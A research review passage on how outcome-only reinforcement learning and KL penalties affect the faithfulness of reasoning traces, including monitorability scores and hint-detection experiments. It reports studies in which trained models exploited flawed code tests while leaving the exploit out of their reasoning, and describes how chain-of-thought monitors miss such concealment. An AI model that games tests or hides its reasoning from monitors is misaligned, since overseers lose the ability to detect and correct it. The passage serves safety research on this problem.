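A language reward controls only which language a trace is in. The KL penalty is a more general way to keep traces readable. It penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model, which usually writes ordinary prose, so a model that stays close to it should too. But a trace can resemble the reference model's writing and still leave out what determined the answer. In a controlled experiment on two 32-billion-parameter models, the penalty made traces less faithful.

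### What training recipes do

DeepSeek kept the penalty when it applied zero RL to Qwen2.5-32B, with the same settings as for R1-Zero. A model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company kept replacing the reference model to balance exploration against stability. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a GRPO variant from ByteDance and its university partners, cites the same movement as a reason to drop the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its models, *MiMo* (2025), and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) also omit it.

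| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, 32B run | 0.001, with the reference replaced every 400 steps | Balances exploration and stability |
| *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 0.0001 up to 14B, 0.001 for larger models | Limits movement away from the reference |
| Xie and colleagues, 7B | 0.001 | Follows the original GRPO recipe |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | None | The penalty slowed training and lowered scores |
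| *DAPO* | None | Learning to reason at length moves the model far from its start anyway |
| *Olmo 3* | None | Allows freer updates without making training unstable |
| *MiMo* | None | Lets the model improve further without making training unstable |
| *Aryabhata 2* | None | The trained and reference models didn't both fit in memory |

None of these reasons concerns faithfulness. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* compared 7-billion-parameter runs with the penalty in the loss, in the reward, and absent. The run without it had the best scores and the longest responses, but the comparison didn't cover what the traces revealed. Xie and colleagues used the penalty but sometimes found it better to remove it, especially when the starting model was strong.

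The penalty doesn't guarantee readable traces either, at least at these strengths. R1-Zero mixed languages, Xie and colleagues' model added Chinese words to English reasoning, and Mistral-7B wrote gibberish in the SimpleRL-Zoo experiments, all with a KL penalty. The traces might have been worse without it, but none of these runs was compared with a matching run that left the penalty out. DeepSeek tested its language reward on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model and found that the traces stayed consistent in language with the reward, but mixed languages more as training went on without it.

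### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported an experiment in which they varied only the KL penalty. While reading responses from two earlier runs, they had noticed that both models had learned to exploit flaws in the tests that checked their code, but only the one trained without the penalty wrote in its traces that it was doing so.

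In training, the model had to write programs, and the automatic tests had three known flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem. The researchers described the flaws in the prompt and asked the model not to exploit them. They chose problems that the model could solve less than 2% of the time, so it could rarely pass the tests without exploiting a flaw. The model earned rewards for passing the tests and for putting its reasoning inside the right tags, but not for the content of its reasoning.

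A language model then judged whether each trace matched the program that followed. It counted a trace as unfaithful if, for example, the program exploited a flaw that the trace never discussed. Earlier sections called this concealment.

Olmo-3-32B learned to exploit the tests both without a KL penalty and with a KL coefficient of 0.02. It mostly admitted this in its traces when trained without the penalty, but mostly didn't when trained with it. The traces were less faithful with the penalty in all three repetitions, each with a different random seed.

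The contrast was weaker for Qwen-2.5-32B. Its traces were often unfaithful even without the penalty, and nearly always with it. Golechha and colleagues suggest that Qwen's earlier fine-tuning may have included correct reasoning on similar problems, which would make the model write an ordinary solution even when its program did something else.

### How a small penalty can change the trace

The penalty acts like a small extra reward on every token. For a token $o_t$, Golechha and colleagues' argument gives this reward as

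$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t)}{\pi_\theta(o_t)}$$

where both probabilities depend on the question and the text so far. The reward is negative when the trained model gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does. Suppose a token that begins a sentence about an exploit has a probability of 0.5 in the trained model and 0.001 in the reference model. With $\beta=0.02$, its implicit reward is $0.02\times\ln(0.002)\approx-0.12$.

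In GRPO, this reward enters as a separate term in each token's update. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives a formula for how strongly an update pushes a token's probability up or down. Leaving out GRPO's limit on step size, it is

$$A_i+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t)}{\pi_\theta(o_t)}-1\right)$$

For the same token, the second term is $0.02\times(0.002-1)\approx-0.02$. An advantage of +1.29, as in the eight-response example, would easily outweigh it.

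If two responses to the same problem both exploit the tests, they receive the same advantage, whether or not their traces mention the exploit. The outcome reward therefore doesn't favour either trace, but the KL penalty favours the one that sounds more like the reference model. Over many tokens and updates, even a weak preference can change how the model usually writes.

When the model can't exploit the tests without reasoning about how, the outcome reward does distinguish between traces that describe the exploit and traces that don't. Responses that leave out this reasoning fail the tests, so they get a lower advantage. The difference in advantage can be far larger than the KL penalty, and training then favours traces that describe the exploit.

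Golechha and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the training loss, though they cite earlier work in which as little as 1% restricted a model's exploration. The reasoning also diverged much less from the reference model in a run with unfaithful traces than in one where the researchers discouraged unfaithfulness.

### When the penalty conflicts with the outcome reward

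Golechha and colleagues relate their result to a framework from Google DeepMind, which divides a reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends only on the trace. The framework distinguishes three relationships between the two parts:

- They are aligned if writing a trace that scores well also helps the model produce a better output. A reward for correct intermediate steps is an example.
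- They are orthogonal if a trace can score well and still describe how the model produced the output. A reward for reasoning in Cantonese is orthogonal, because a model can describe an exploit in Cantonese.
- They are in conflict if a trace that scores well can't describe what the model does to earn the output reward. This happens when developers penalise any mention of an exploit but still reward programs that use it.

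The framework predicts that a KL penalty makes traces harder to monitor only when it conflicts with the outcome reward, and whether it does depends on the task. On an ordinary mathematics problem, the reference model's usual style can describe the calculation, so the penalty is probably orthogonal to the reward. They conflict when the reward favours something the reference model rarely writes about, such as cheating on a test. Even then, the penalty only discourages an honest description and doesn't rule it out.

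Golechha and colleagues expect four outcomes, depending on the conditions.

| Can the model exploit the tests? | Can it do so without written reasoning? | KL penalty | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | It makes a genuine attempt, with a faithful trace |
| Yes | No | Either | It exploits the tests and says so |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It exploits the tests without saying so |
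| Yes | Yes | No | It exploits the tests and says so by default, though the trace may drift |

Their experiments test only the cases in which the model can exploit the tests without reasoning, since the prompt described the tests' flaws. Olmo's results match the table in both cases, but Qwen's traces were often unfaithful without a penalty, contrary to the last row. The study of eleven finished models indirectly supports the second row, because those models rarely failed to mention a hint when using it required a calculation. The first row is too optimistic for small models. Yu and colleagues' puzzles contained no planted exploit, yet the trained model's answers often barely depended on its traces.

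Models may often be able to exploit tests without written reasoning. Golechha and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini several sets of tasks with known exploits, and the models could almost always find the exploits without reasoning.

### Changing the penalty

If the penalty on the trace causes the problem, removing it should help. Golechha and colleagues applied the penalty only to the program, which roughly halved the rate of unfaithful traces.

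The researchers also kept the full KL penalty and subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the judge found a trace unfaithful. A successful exploit earned 4, so the model still gained by exploiting the tests. The traces became faithful, but the same judge supplied the training signal and measured the result, so the model may partly have learned to write what the judge accepted. The researchers raise this concern about rewarding faithfulness directly.

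The two models with faithful traces, one trained without a KL penalty and the other penalized for unfaithful traces, also behaved worse on other tests of misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons openly about exploiting tests may absorb the bad behaviour more deeply. If they are right, removing the KL penalty would make an exploit easier to detect but could make the model more likely to misbehave elsewhere.

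### What the closed form predicts

The best policy under a KL penalty keeps the reference model's mixture of traces for each output. A trained model that exploits the tests should therefore mention the exploit as often as the reference model does in the rare cases where it exploits them. The formula for the best policy thus gives no reason to expect the penalty to make traces unfaithful.

That rate could be high or low. Suppose the reference model discusses an exploit in one of every 10,000 responses and uses it in half of them, or 5 per 100,000 responses. If it also exploits the tests after one in 1,000 ordinary traces, that adds about 100 exploits, and about 95% of the total go unmentioned. If it does so after only one in a million ordinary traces, about 2% go unmentioned. The formula is compatible with Golechha and colleagues' result, but predicting that result would require knowing these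 rates for the starting model.

A commenter on the study described the same trade-off as two opposing effects on the KL penalty. Leaving the exploit out of the trace avoids part of the penalty, because the trace stays close to what the reference model would write. But it raises the penalty on the program, because the reference model would rarely exploit the tests after an ordinary trace. Omitting the exploit from the trace earns more reward if the reduction is larger than the increase.

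GRPO doesn't properly weigh these two penalties against each other. In PPO, developers usually subtract the penalty from the reward, so the update to each token also accounts for later divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO instead adds the penalty directly to the loss. In the survey's formula, the penalty on a token depends only on that token's own probabilities. The penalty therefore pulls a trace towards ordinary wording without accounting for the surprising program that follows. This should make silent exploitation more common than the closed form implies.

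The same feature of GRPO may explain why applying the penalty only to the program didn't solve the problem. In theory, this penalty should favor the trace that makes the exploit most likely under the reference model, which would probably be a trace that discusses the exploit. But in GRPO, the penalty on the program doesn't train the model to write such a trace. This explanation is inferred from the form of the loss, and researchers could test it by repeating the run with the penalty in the reward.

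The closed form also doesn't explain why Olmo's traces were mostly faithful without a penalty, because without one, every policy that earns the full reward is equally good. Olmo probably kept describing what it was about to do because nothing in the reward discouraged it.

### The missing experiment on small models

Golechha and colleagues call their work preliminary, and it covers only two models and three exploits. Their KL coefficient of 0.02 is 20 times DeepSeek's and 200 times *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s for its smaller models. A weaker penalty might have little effect on the trace in a short run. Replacing the reference model with a copy of the trained model, as DeepSeek did, would probably weaken the effect further. If the trained model had already started writing about exploits, the new reference model would too, and the penalty would no longer discourage it.

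There appears to be no controlled comparison that varies the KL penalty in a model under 10 billion parameters and measures faithfulness or legibility. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes fairly close. It describes training Llama 3.1 8B with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with another language model scoring the responses. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed that every version had learned to exploit the scoring model to a similar degree. Even a strong penalty may therefore fail to prevent reward hacking, but the experiment didn't test whether the reasoning traces revealed the hacking. Arditi and colleagues also used a KL penalty when training their loan model, which never gave nationality as its reason, but they had no matching run without the penalty.

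A small group could run the missing experiment by training two instruction-tuned models of about 3 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama, with three versions of the penalty: none, 0.02 on every token, and 0.02 on the answer only. Each version would need at least three random seeds.

The experiment should use two tasks. In one, the model could earn the reward by copying a number from the prompt. In the other, it would first have to do a multi-step calculation on that number. This makes 36 runs, which would cost about $1,000 based on the TinyZero project's reported cost of under $30 per run, though longer responses would cost more. Further runs with the commonly used KL coefficient of 0.001 would show whether it has the same effect.

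The comparison should match models by how often they use the shortcut, as well as by training step. A KL penalty can slow learning, so a model trained with one might produce fewer unfaithful responses because it had not yet learned the shortcut. The researchers should also sample the starting model many times to measure how often it mentions the shortcut when it uses it, since the closed form predicts that this rate will persist.

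They would need to measure more than whether the trace mentions the shortcut. CIR would show whether the answer depends on the trace, and counts of mixed-language and unfinished responses would roughly indicate legibility. Faithfulness measures based on KL divergence are less suitable here. Jia and colleagues found that one such measure became unstable when reinforcement learning had made a model almost certain of its answers. They found that a measure based on gradients, which track how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text, was steadier. CIR should be less prone to this instability because the divergence it uses has an upper limit.

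If the penalty made the models hide the shortcut on the copying task but not on the calculation task, Golechha and colleagues' explanation would probably apply to small models too. If it had no effect on either task, the cause might be the weaker models, the simpler tasks or the way the models wrote their reasoning before training. The small models in the cue experiments rarely mentioned hints even before training, so the penalty might have few admissions to remove. It would therefore help to include a version of each model that has first learned to admit using cues, as Turpin and colleagues' model did.

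## How much depends on the base model's size and pretraining?

Among the Qwen models that Yu and colleagues trained, the smallest ended up with uninformative traces most often. But size is only part of the explanation, because models of the same size respond very differently to outcome-only training depending on their pretraining data. The evidence on pretraining mostly concerns accuracy and reasoning style, so it shows which traces a model can write but not whether its answers depend on them.

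### Three sizes of Qwen and one Llama

Besides Qwen2.5-3B, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 3B on the same puzzles. The 1.5B model ended training with low CIR and SR on most tasks. The 7B model still had CIR close to zero on some tasks, but its SR generally rose during training. The larger model therefore more often wrote reasoning that another model could follow, even on tasks where it didn't need that reasoning itself. Llama also had low scores on many tasks, so the problem isn't limited to Qwen.

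The correlation between gains in accuracy and changes in the trace measures also varied with model size. The table gives the rank correlation across tasks for each measure.

| Model | Accuracy and CIR | Accuracy and SR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.17 |

When the smallest model improved at a task, its answers usually came to depend more on its traces. Neither correlation for the 7-billion-parameter model was statistically significant. This contrast is weak evidence of a real difference, because the reported p-values imply that the correlations covered only about 33 tasks for the smallest model and 28 for the largest. With so few tasks, a gap as wide as the one between correlations of 0.59 and 0.22 would occur by chance roughly one time in ten.

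Yu and colleagues also chose the tasks to suit the 3-billion-parameter model. Some were probably too hard for the smallest model, so guessing may explain part of its low CIR. The 7-billion-parameter model already did well before training and had less room to improve. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of size and difficulty. The appendix's remark about the geometry task may name the wrong model, so it adds no evidence about size.

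### Ten base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* compared a broader range of model families by applying RL directly to ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It trained each model on about 8,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The setup was not quite identical across models, since some of the weaker ones received easier problems and a simpler prompt.

GPT-4o checked the responses to a set of olympiad problems for four behaviours: setting subgoals, verifying intermediate results, enumerating cases, and backtracking after an error. The table shows eight of the models and their average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

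| Base model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% | 20.9% | Subgoals four to five times as common |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5% | 36.1% | Subgoals four to five times as common |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | Common from the start, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | Common from the start, little change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | Verification and enumeration three to four times as common |
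| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% | 29.2% | Verification and enumeration three to four times as common |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3% | 18.6% | Rare throughout |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0% to about 50% |

After training, Llama-3.1-8B was barely more accurate than a Qwen model one-sixteenth its size. Among the five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, final accuracy ranged from 18.6% for Mistral to 59.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is not in the table. The easier training problems may explain some of this spread, but Llama and Mistral were already much less accurate than Qwen before training.

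Training changed behaviours such as verification most in models that had rarely shown them. But a model may check its answer after settling on it, so more verification doesn't mean that the answer depends more on the trace. The checks may not improve accuracy either. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses per question from the much larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On nearly half of the questions, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

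Supervised fine-tuning can also suppress these behaviours before reinforcement learning begins. *SimpleRL-Zoo* first fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions, and after 500 steps of fine-tuning, verification and enumeration declined late in the reinforcement learning run. When the fine-tuning used general instruction data instead, the best average accuracy after reinforcement learning fell from 49.6% with no fine-tuning to 44.6% with 20 steps and 33.5% with 2,000. Yu and colleagues' models had all been instruction-tuned, which may have limited the reasoning they could develop, though the evidence for this comes from a much larger model.

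### Length, format and difficulty

Longer responses are not a reliable sign that a model is learning to reason, although researchers often treat them as one. Most of the Qwen2.5 models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* wrote longer responses without reflecting more often, and Mistral-7B's gibberish also made its responses longer. Counting words such as "wait" and "recheck" was also unreliable. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, these words stayed rare even though GPT-4o detected a clear rise in verification and other behaviours.

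The training algorithm can also lengthen responses. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, and under standard GRPO its accuracy and response length rose together, much as they had for R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length. *SimpleRL-Zoo* had already removed GRPO's division by length, so that division cannot explain its longer responses.

A very short trace is more informative than a long one about whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. A single vague sentence leaves little for the answer to depend on, whereas a long trace may or may not contain the steps that produced the answer. In Yu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, trace length correlated with CIR at 0.70 and with SR at 0.59.

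Strict format rules harmed weak base models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* compared its usual reward with one that gave −1 to any response without its final answer in a box. With this penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B could follow the format from the start, but it became less accurate later in training, and its traces became shorter.

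Such a rule can favor a wrong answer over a right one. Suppose that, in a group of eight responses, two give the right answer without a box, five give a wrong answer without a box, and one gives a wrong answer in a box. The first seven earn −1 and the last earns 0. The mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the boxed wrong answer has an advantage of +2.65 and the two right answers each have −0.38. GRPO would make the successful reasoning less likely and the failed reasoning in the boxed response more likely. Xie and colleagues' format penalty carried less of this risk because their instruction-tuned model would be better able to follow the format.

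Problems that are too hard cause a similar failure, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that Mistral-7B did worse as its training problems got harder, and on the hardest set its responses grew longer with no gain in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, became less accurate and gave shorter responses when trained on easier problems, probably because it could already solve them without much reasoning.

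### Habits learned before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in nearly all the base models they examined, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check" or "verify again", while Llama models tended to write "think again". The researchers suspect that these differences in wording come from the pretraining data.

They also tested the effect of pretraining at a fixed size by training three versions of Llama 3.2 3B with Dr. GRPO. The first was the base model. The second was the base model after further pretraining on FineMath, a collection of mathematical text. The third was pretrained on FineMath and then on mathematics questions joined to their answers.

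| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Average accuracy before RL | Average accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With FineMath | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With FineMath and question–answer text | 0.14% | 20.7% |

Extra pretraining roughly tripled the final accuracy without adding any parameters. The version that started with the lowest accuracy finished with the highest, so a low starting score doesn't always mean a model has little potential to improve. The last version also received the most training, which makes it hard to tell whether the question–answer format or the additional mathematics mattered more.

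A low starting score can simply reflect an unsuitable prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question, but 0.0% with the R1 template. Measured gains can be misleading for the same reason. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025), Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues report that GRPO raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3.8% to 57.4% on MATH500. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports a rise from 29.6% to 59.0% for the same base model and test. The final scores are similar, but the gain in the first study is almost twice as large because its starting score is much lower.

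*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) shows that supplying the first two tokens of a response can bring out reasoning that a base model has already learned, without changing its weights. When Olmo-3-7B had to begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model (zero RL) reached 75%. Qwen3-14B improved from 72% to 87% when it began with "Alright,", about the same as after reinforcement learning.

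The method also worked on some smaller models. A two-token opening accounted for about 72% of the gain from reinforcement learning in SmolLM3-3B and about 81% in Qwen3-4B. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only 2 to 3 points because it already wrote out solutions.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the training data. "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in a late stage of Olmo's pretraining. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated the stage. With "Chicken" as the opening word, accuracy was 37.2% after training on the edited data and 2.4% after training on the unedited data. "Chicken" had become a signal to reason because of the text that usually followed it.

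Reinforcement learning made the useful openings more common. In Olmo, it raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65. The trained and base models differed most in their first two tokens, and after that they made similar predictions when given the same preceding text. This fits the earlier point that changing one early token can redirect a whole trace while adding little KL divergence.

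When the style of the traces changes during training, the model may therefore be switching to a style it had already learned. Olmo used checking phrases in 97% of responses that began with "Okay" but in only 5% of those that began with "To". If training mainly changes the opening, the trained model may also inherit the relation between trace and answer from the base model. Wang and colleagues didn't measure that relation, and their token comparison could miss a change confined to the answer because the answer comes at a different position in each response. Researchers could check by giving the base and trained models the same opening and comparing their CIR.

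Reinforcement learning may do more for models with less relevant pretraining. With 16 attempts per problem, the Olmo base model solved 94.0% of MATH500 at least once, close to its trained version's 97.6%. For Mistral-Small-24B, *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports a gap of at least 13 points between the trained and base models on harder competition problems, even with 128 attempts. The trained Mistral could solve problems that its base model rarely or never solved.

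### A comparison that aimed to improve faithfulness

In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou of Utrecht University tested whether GRPO or direct preference optimization (DPO) makes traces more faithful. They applied both methods to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GSM8K problems. Their GRPO reward covered the format and the consistency of the numbers in the trace as well as the final answer, so it was not outcome-only.

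At 14 billion parameters, GRPO produced more faithful reasoning traces than DPO by both of the study's measures. A language-model judge gave GRPO's traces an average score of 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.576 for DPO's. At 1.5 billion parameters, the averages were only 0.120 for GRPO and 0.134 for DPO.

These scores don't show that larger models are more faithful. The judge rated whether the reasoning was coherent and correct, and the other measure tested whether it supported a reference explanation. A post-hoc rationalization could score well on both, and neither tested whether altering the trace changed the answer.

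The smaller models also performed badly after GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model answered only 5.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 25% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 72% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Roy and colleagues measured 73.3% on GSM8K for the 3-billion-parameter base model without reinforcement learning. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the collapse to using the same training settings at every size. Their results are better evidence about those settings than about what small models can learn.

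### Two opposing effects of size

A smaller model can usually do less computation in a single forward pass, so it should need written steps on more tasks, which makes its answers depend more on its traces. But it also writes fewer useful traces for training to reinforce.

Suppose a model answers some task correctly 90% of the time after a useful trace, and 10% of the time after any other trace, when it has to guess. Also suppose a larger model writes a useful trace in 30% of its responses and a smaller model does so in 2%.

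| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of eight with at least one useful trace | 94% | 15% |
| Right answers that follow a useful trace | 79% | 16% |

GRPO still favours the useful traces on average. But 85% of the smaller model's groups contain none, and in those groups it can only reinforce whatever text preceded a lucky guess. Sampling 32 responses instead of eight would raise the share of the smaller model's groups with a useful trace from 15% to 48%. *SimpleRL-Zoo* found that the same increase in group size raised Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy by about 6 points after 100 steps, while groups of one or four made its training unstable.

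Roy and colleagues found direct evidence that small models sample few useful traces. Early in training, Qwen2.5-0.5B's groups of responses often contained no right answer. Most of their experiments rewarded agreement among the model's own answers, but they also ran ordinary GRPO with the true answers. In those runs, the 0.5-billion-parameter model improved from 23.4% to 33.8% on MATH500 but fell from 26.4% to 25.1% on GSM8K, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved on both.

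The evidence that small models need their written steps on more tasks than larger models do is indirect. That need would explain why CIR and accuracy rose together in Yu and colleagues' smallest model, and why probes could predict a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers only late in its reasoning. To test this directly, researchers could train models of each size with and without reasoning, as Yu and colleagues did at 3 billion parameters, and count the tasks on which reasoning helped.

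Extra pretraining on mathematics probably helped Llama 3.2 3B write useful traces more often, but it didn't make the network any larger. A small model with suitable pretraining might therefore be the most likely to depend on its traces, because it still needs the steps and can write them often enough for the reward to reinforce them. Measuring CIR in Liu and colleagues' three Llama models would show whether they depend on their traces in this way.

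## When does the same training make traces more informative?

Outcome-only training sometimes makes reasoning traces more informative. On hard mathematics problems, a model's answers came to depend more on its trace. In two small models that had already learned to reason at length, the influence of a hint became easier for a monitor to detect from the traces, mostly early in training. Neither improvement guarantees that the reasoning is correct.

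### Hard mathematics problems

Yu and colleagues applied their usual training to the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56. Both trace measures also rose, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, though they had fallen on many of the ReasoningGym puzzles. A small model can probably compute few of these answers in one step, so writing better calculations was the most promising way to earn more reward.

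Accuracy rose by 45 points, so the 50-point gain above which both measures rose reliably on the puzzles isn't a strict threshold. The traces remained far from complete, since an SR of 0.42 means that the verifier gave a different answer for 58% of them when it couldn't see the question.

One published example asks for the area of the region where $y\ge|x|$ and $y\le3-|x|$. Before training, the model described the two boundaries and stopped when it needed to find their overlap. After training, it calculated that two boundary lines meet at (1.5, 1.5), described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and gave an area of 4.5.

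The answer of 4.5 is correct, but the region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5). Two corners of the model's triangle lie outside it. This trace would probably pass the SR test, because another model could get the answer from it by multiplying the base by half the height, without seeing the question. The answer may also have depended on the trace, even though the geometry is wrong.

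### Does rewarding right answers produce correct reasoning?

Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning, on the assumption that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. They count reasoning as correct only if it gives the necessary and accurate steps towards the right answer, so this assumption will usually hold at the start of training. It fails when flawed reasoning reaches the right answer just as often.

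Their measurements suggest this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO recipe and had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time. On those questions, the share of right answers with correct reasoning had risen, but its median was only about 0.7.

Suppose the model answers one such question correctly 98% of the time, and 30% of those right answers have flawed reasoning. Then 29.4% of all responses have flawed reasoning and a right answer, and at most 2% have flawed reasoning and a wrong answer. Responses with flawed reasoning are therefore right at least 94% of the time (29.4/31.4), so responses with sound reasoning can be right at most about 6 percentage points more often. Wen and colleagues expected this gap to widen during training, but it reaches zero once every answer is right.

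Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a base model has learned mistaken beliefs that happen to lead to right answers. They suspect that training reinforced traces based on such beliefs in R1-Zero and caused its poor readability and language mixing, but they didn't test this.

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same problem in other models. In three models with 1.7, 7 and 70 billion parameters, 20–40% of right answers came with flawed reasoning before reinforcement learning. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was then trained with an outcome-only reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. The exact share depends on which model judges the reasoning, since some flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

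This result is compatible with the theorem. If accuracy doubles from 30% to 60% while the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays at 30%, responses with correct reasoning rise from 21% to 42% of the total. The model reasons correctly twice as often, but someone who sees a right answer has no more reason to trust the steps than before.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the traces had become better training data. They fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on traces from different stages of training. Copies trained on later traces did better on AIME problems, and those trained on the final traces matched the accuracy of the model that had produced them. Even traces with errors became more useful for training. The later traces therefore contained more information about how to solve the problems, whether or not the original model had relied on it.

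These benefits may be smaller for a model that has already learned from a stronger one. Wen and colleagues compared a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with a version that had further reinforcement learning on mathematics. The further-trained version had no clear advantage when both had many attempts at each problem. Similar training on programming did give an advantage that remained over many attempts.

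### Scoring what a monitor can detect

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested whether outcome-only training makes a hint's influence easier to detect. The study used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B for 800 steps, with a reward for completing the task correctly and a smaller one for the right format. Both models had already been trained on long worked reasoning, so this was not zero RL.

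The training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and instruction following. For instruction following, a program checks whether a response meets the conditions in the prompt, such as a word limit. The researchers trained separate models on each subject and on mixtures of subjects.

For testing, they added hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a professor's opinion or what looked like leaked grading code. A monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, knew the hint and judged whether each response showed that it had influenced the answer. The monitorability score is

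$$\text{score}=\text{true-positive rate}\times\text{true-negative rate}$$

The true-positive rate is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of other answers that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything has a true-negative rate of 0, so it scores 0.

The full calculation also allows for answers that would have matched the hint anyway. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in three of four responses with the hint, and in two of eight without it. The hint then accounts for $(0.75-0.25)/0.75=2/3$ of the hinted answers. If the monitor flags one of the three hinted answers, its detection rate is 1/3, and dividing by 2/3 gives a true-positive rate of 0.5.

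The true-negative rate is the geometric mean of two rates, one for responses without the hint and one for responses that had the hint but didn't follow it. If the monitor wrongly flags two of the eight responses without the hint but doesn't flag the fourth hinted response, the true-negative rate is $\sqrt{0.75\times1}\approx0.87$. The score is $0.5\times0.87\approx0.43$.

One more correct detection would double that score, so results for a single question are very noisy. Xiong and colleagues averaged over many questions, excluding those where the hint had no effect. As a model learns, hints may stop affecting its answers to some questions, so scores from before and after training can cover different sets of questions.

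### Early gains and the data behind them

The table shows how the score changed, averaged over both models and over tests of science, programming and general knowledge.

| Training data | Gain in first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
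| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they are measured from the starting model to the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps. If a score only fluctuated around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of six checkpoints would still beat the starting model by about 0.06 on average, as much as the gain from science training. Noise of that size wouldn't explain the larger gains.

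The averages also hide some declines. Training Qwen3-4B on science slightly lowered its score on science questions and lowered it considerably on programming questions.

Instruction-following data helped even when it came late. Xiong and colleagues trained models on the other three subjects for 600 steps, then on instruction following for 600 more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a peak score of 0.566, compared with 0.420 when it trained only on the other subjects. For Qwen3-4B, the peaks were 0.639 and 0.542. The two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, but the table shows only small gains late in training, which suggests that extra steps alone would not have raised the scores this much.

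Being good at following instructions didn't by itself make a model easier to monitor. Among models not trained on instruction-following data, that ability had a weak or negative correlation with the score. Perhaps learning to satisfy a list of conditions teaches a model to go through everything in the prompt, including a hint. Greater general ability didn't ensure a higher score either. Training only on instruction following raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score but substantially lowered its performance on other tasks.

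### Did the answers rely more on the traces?

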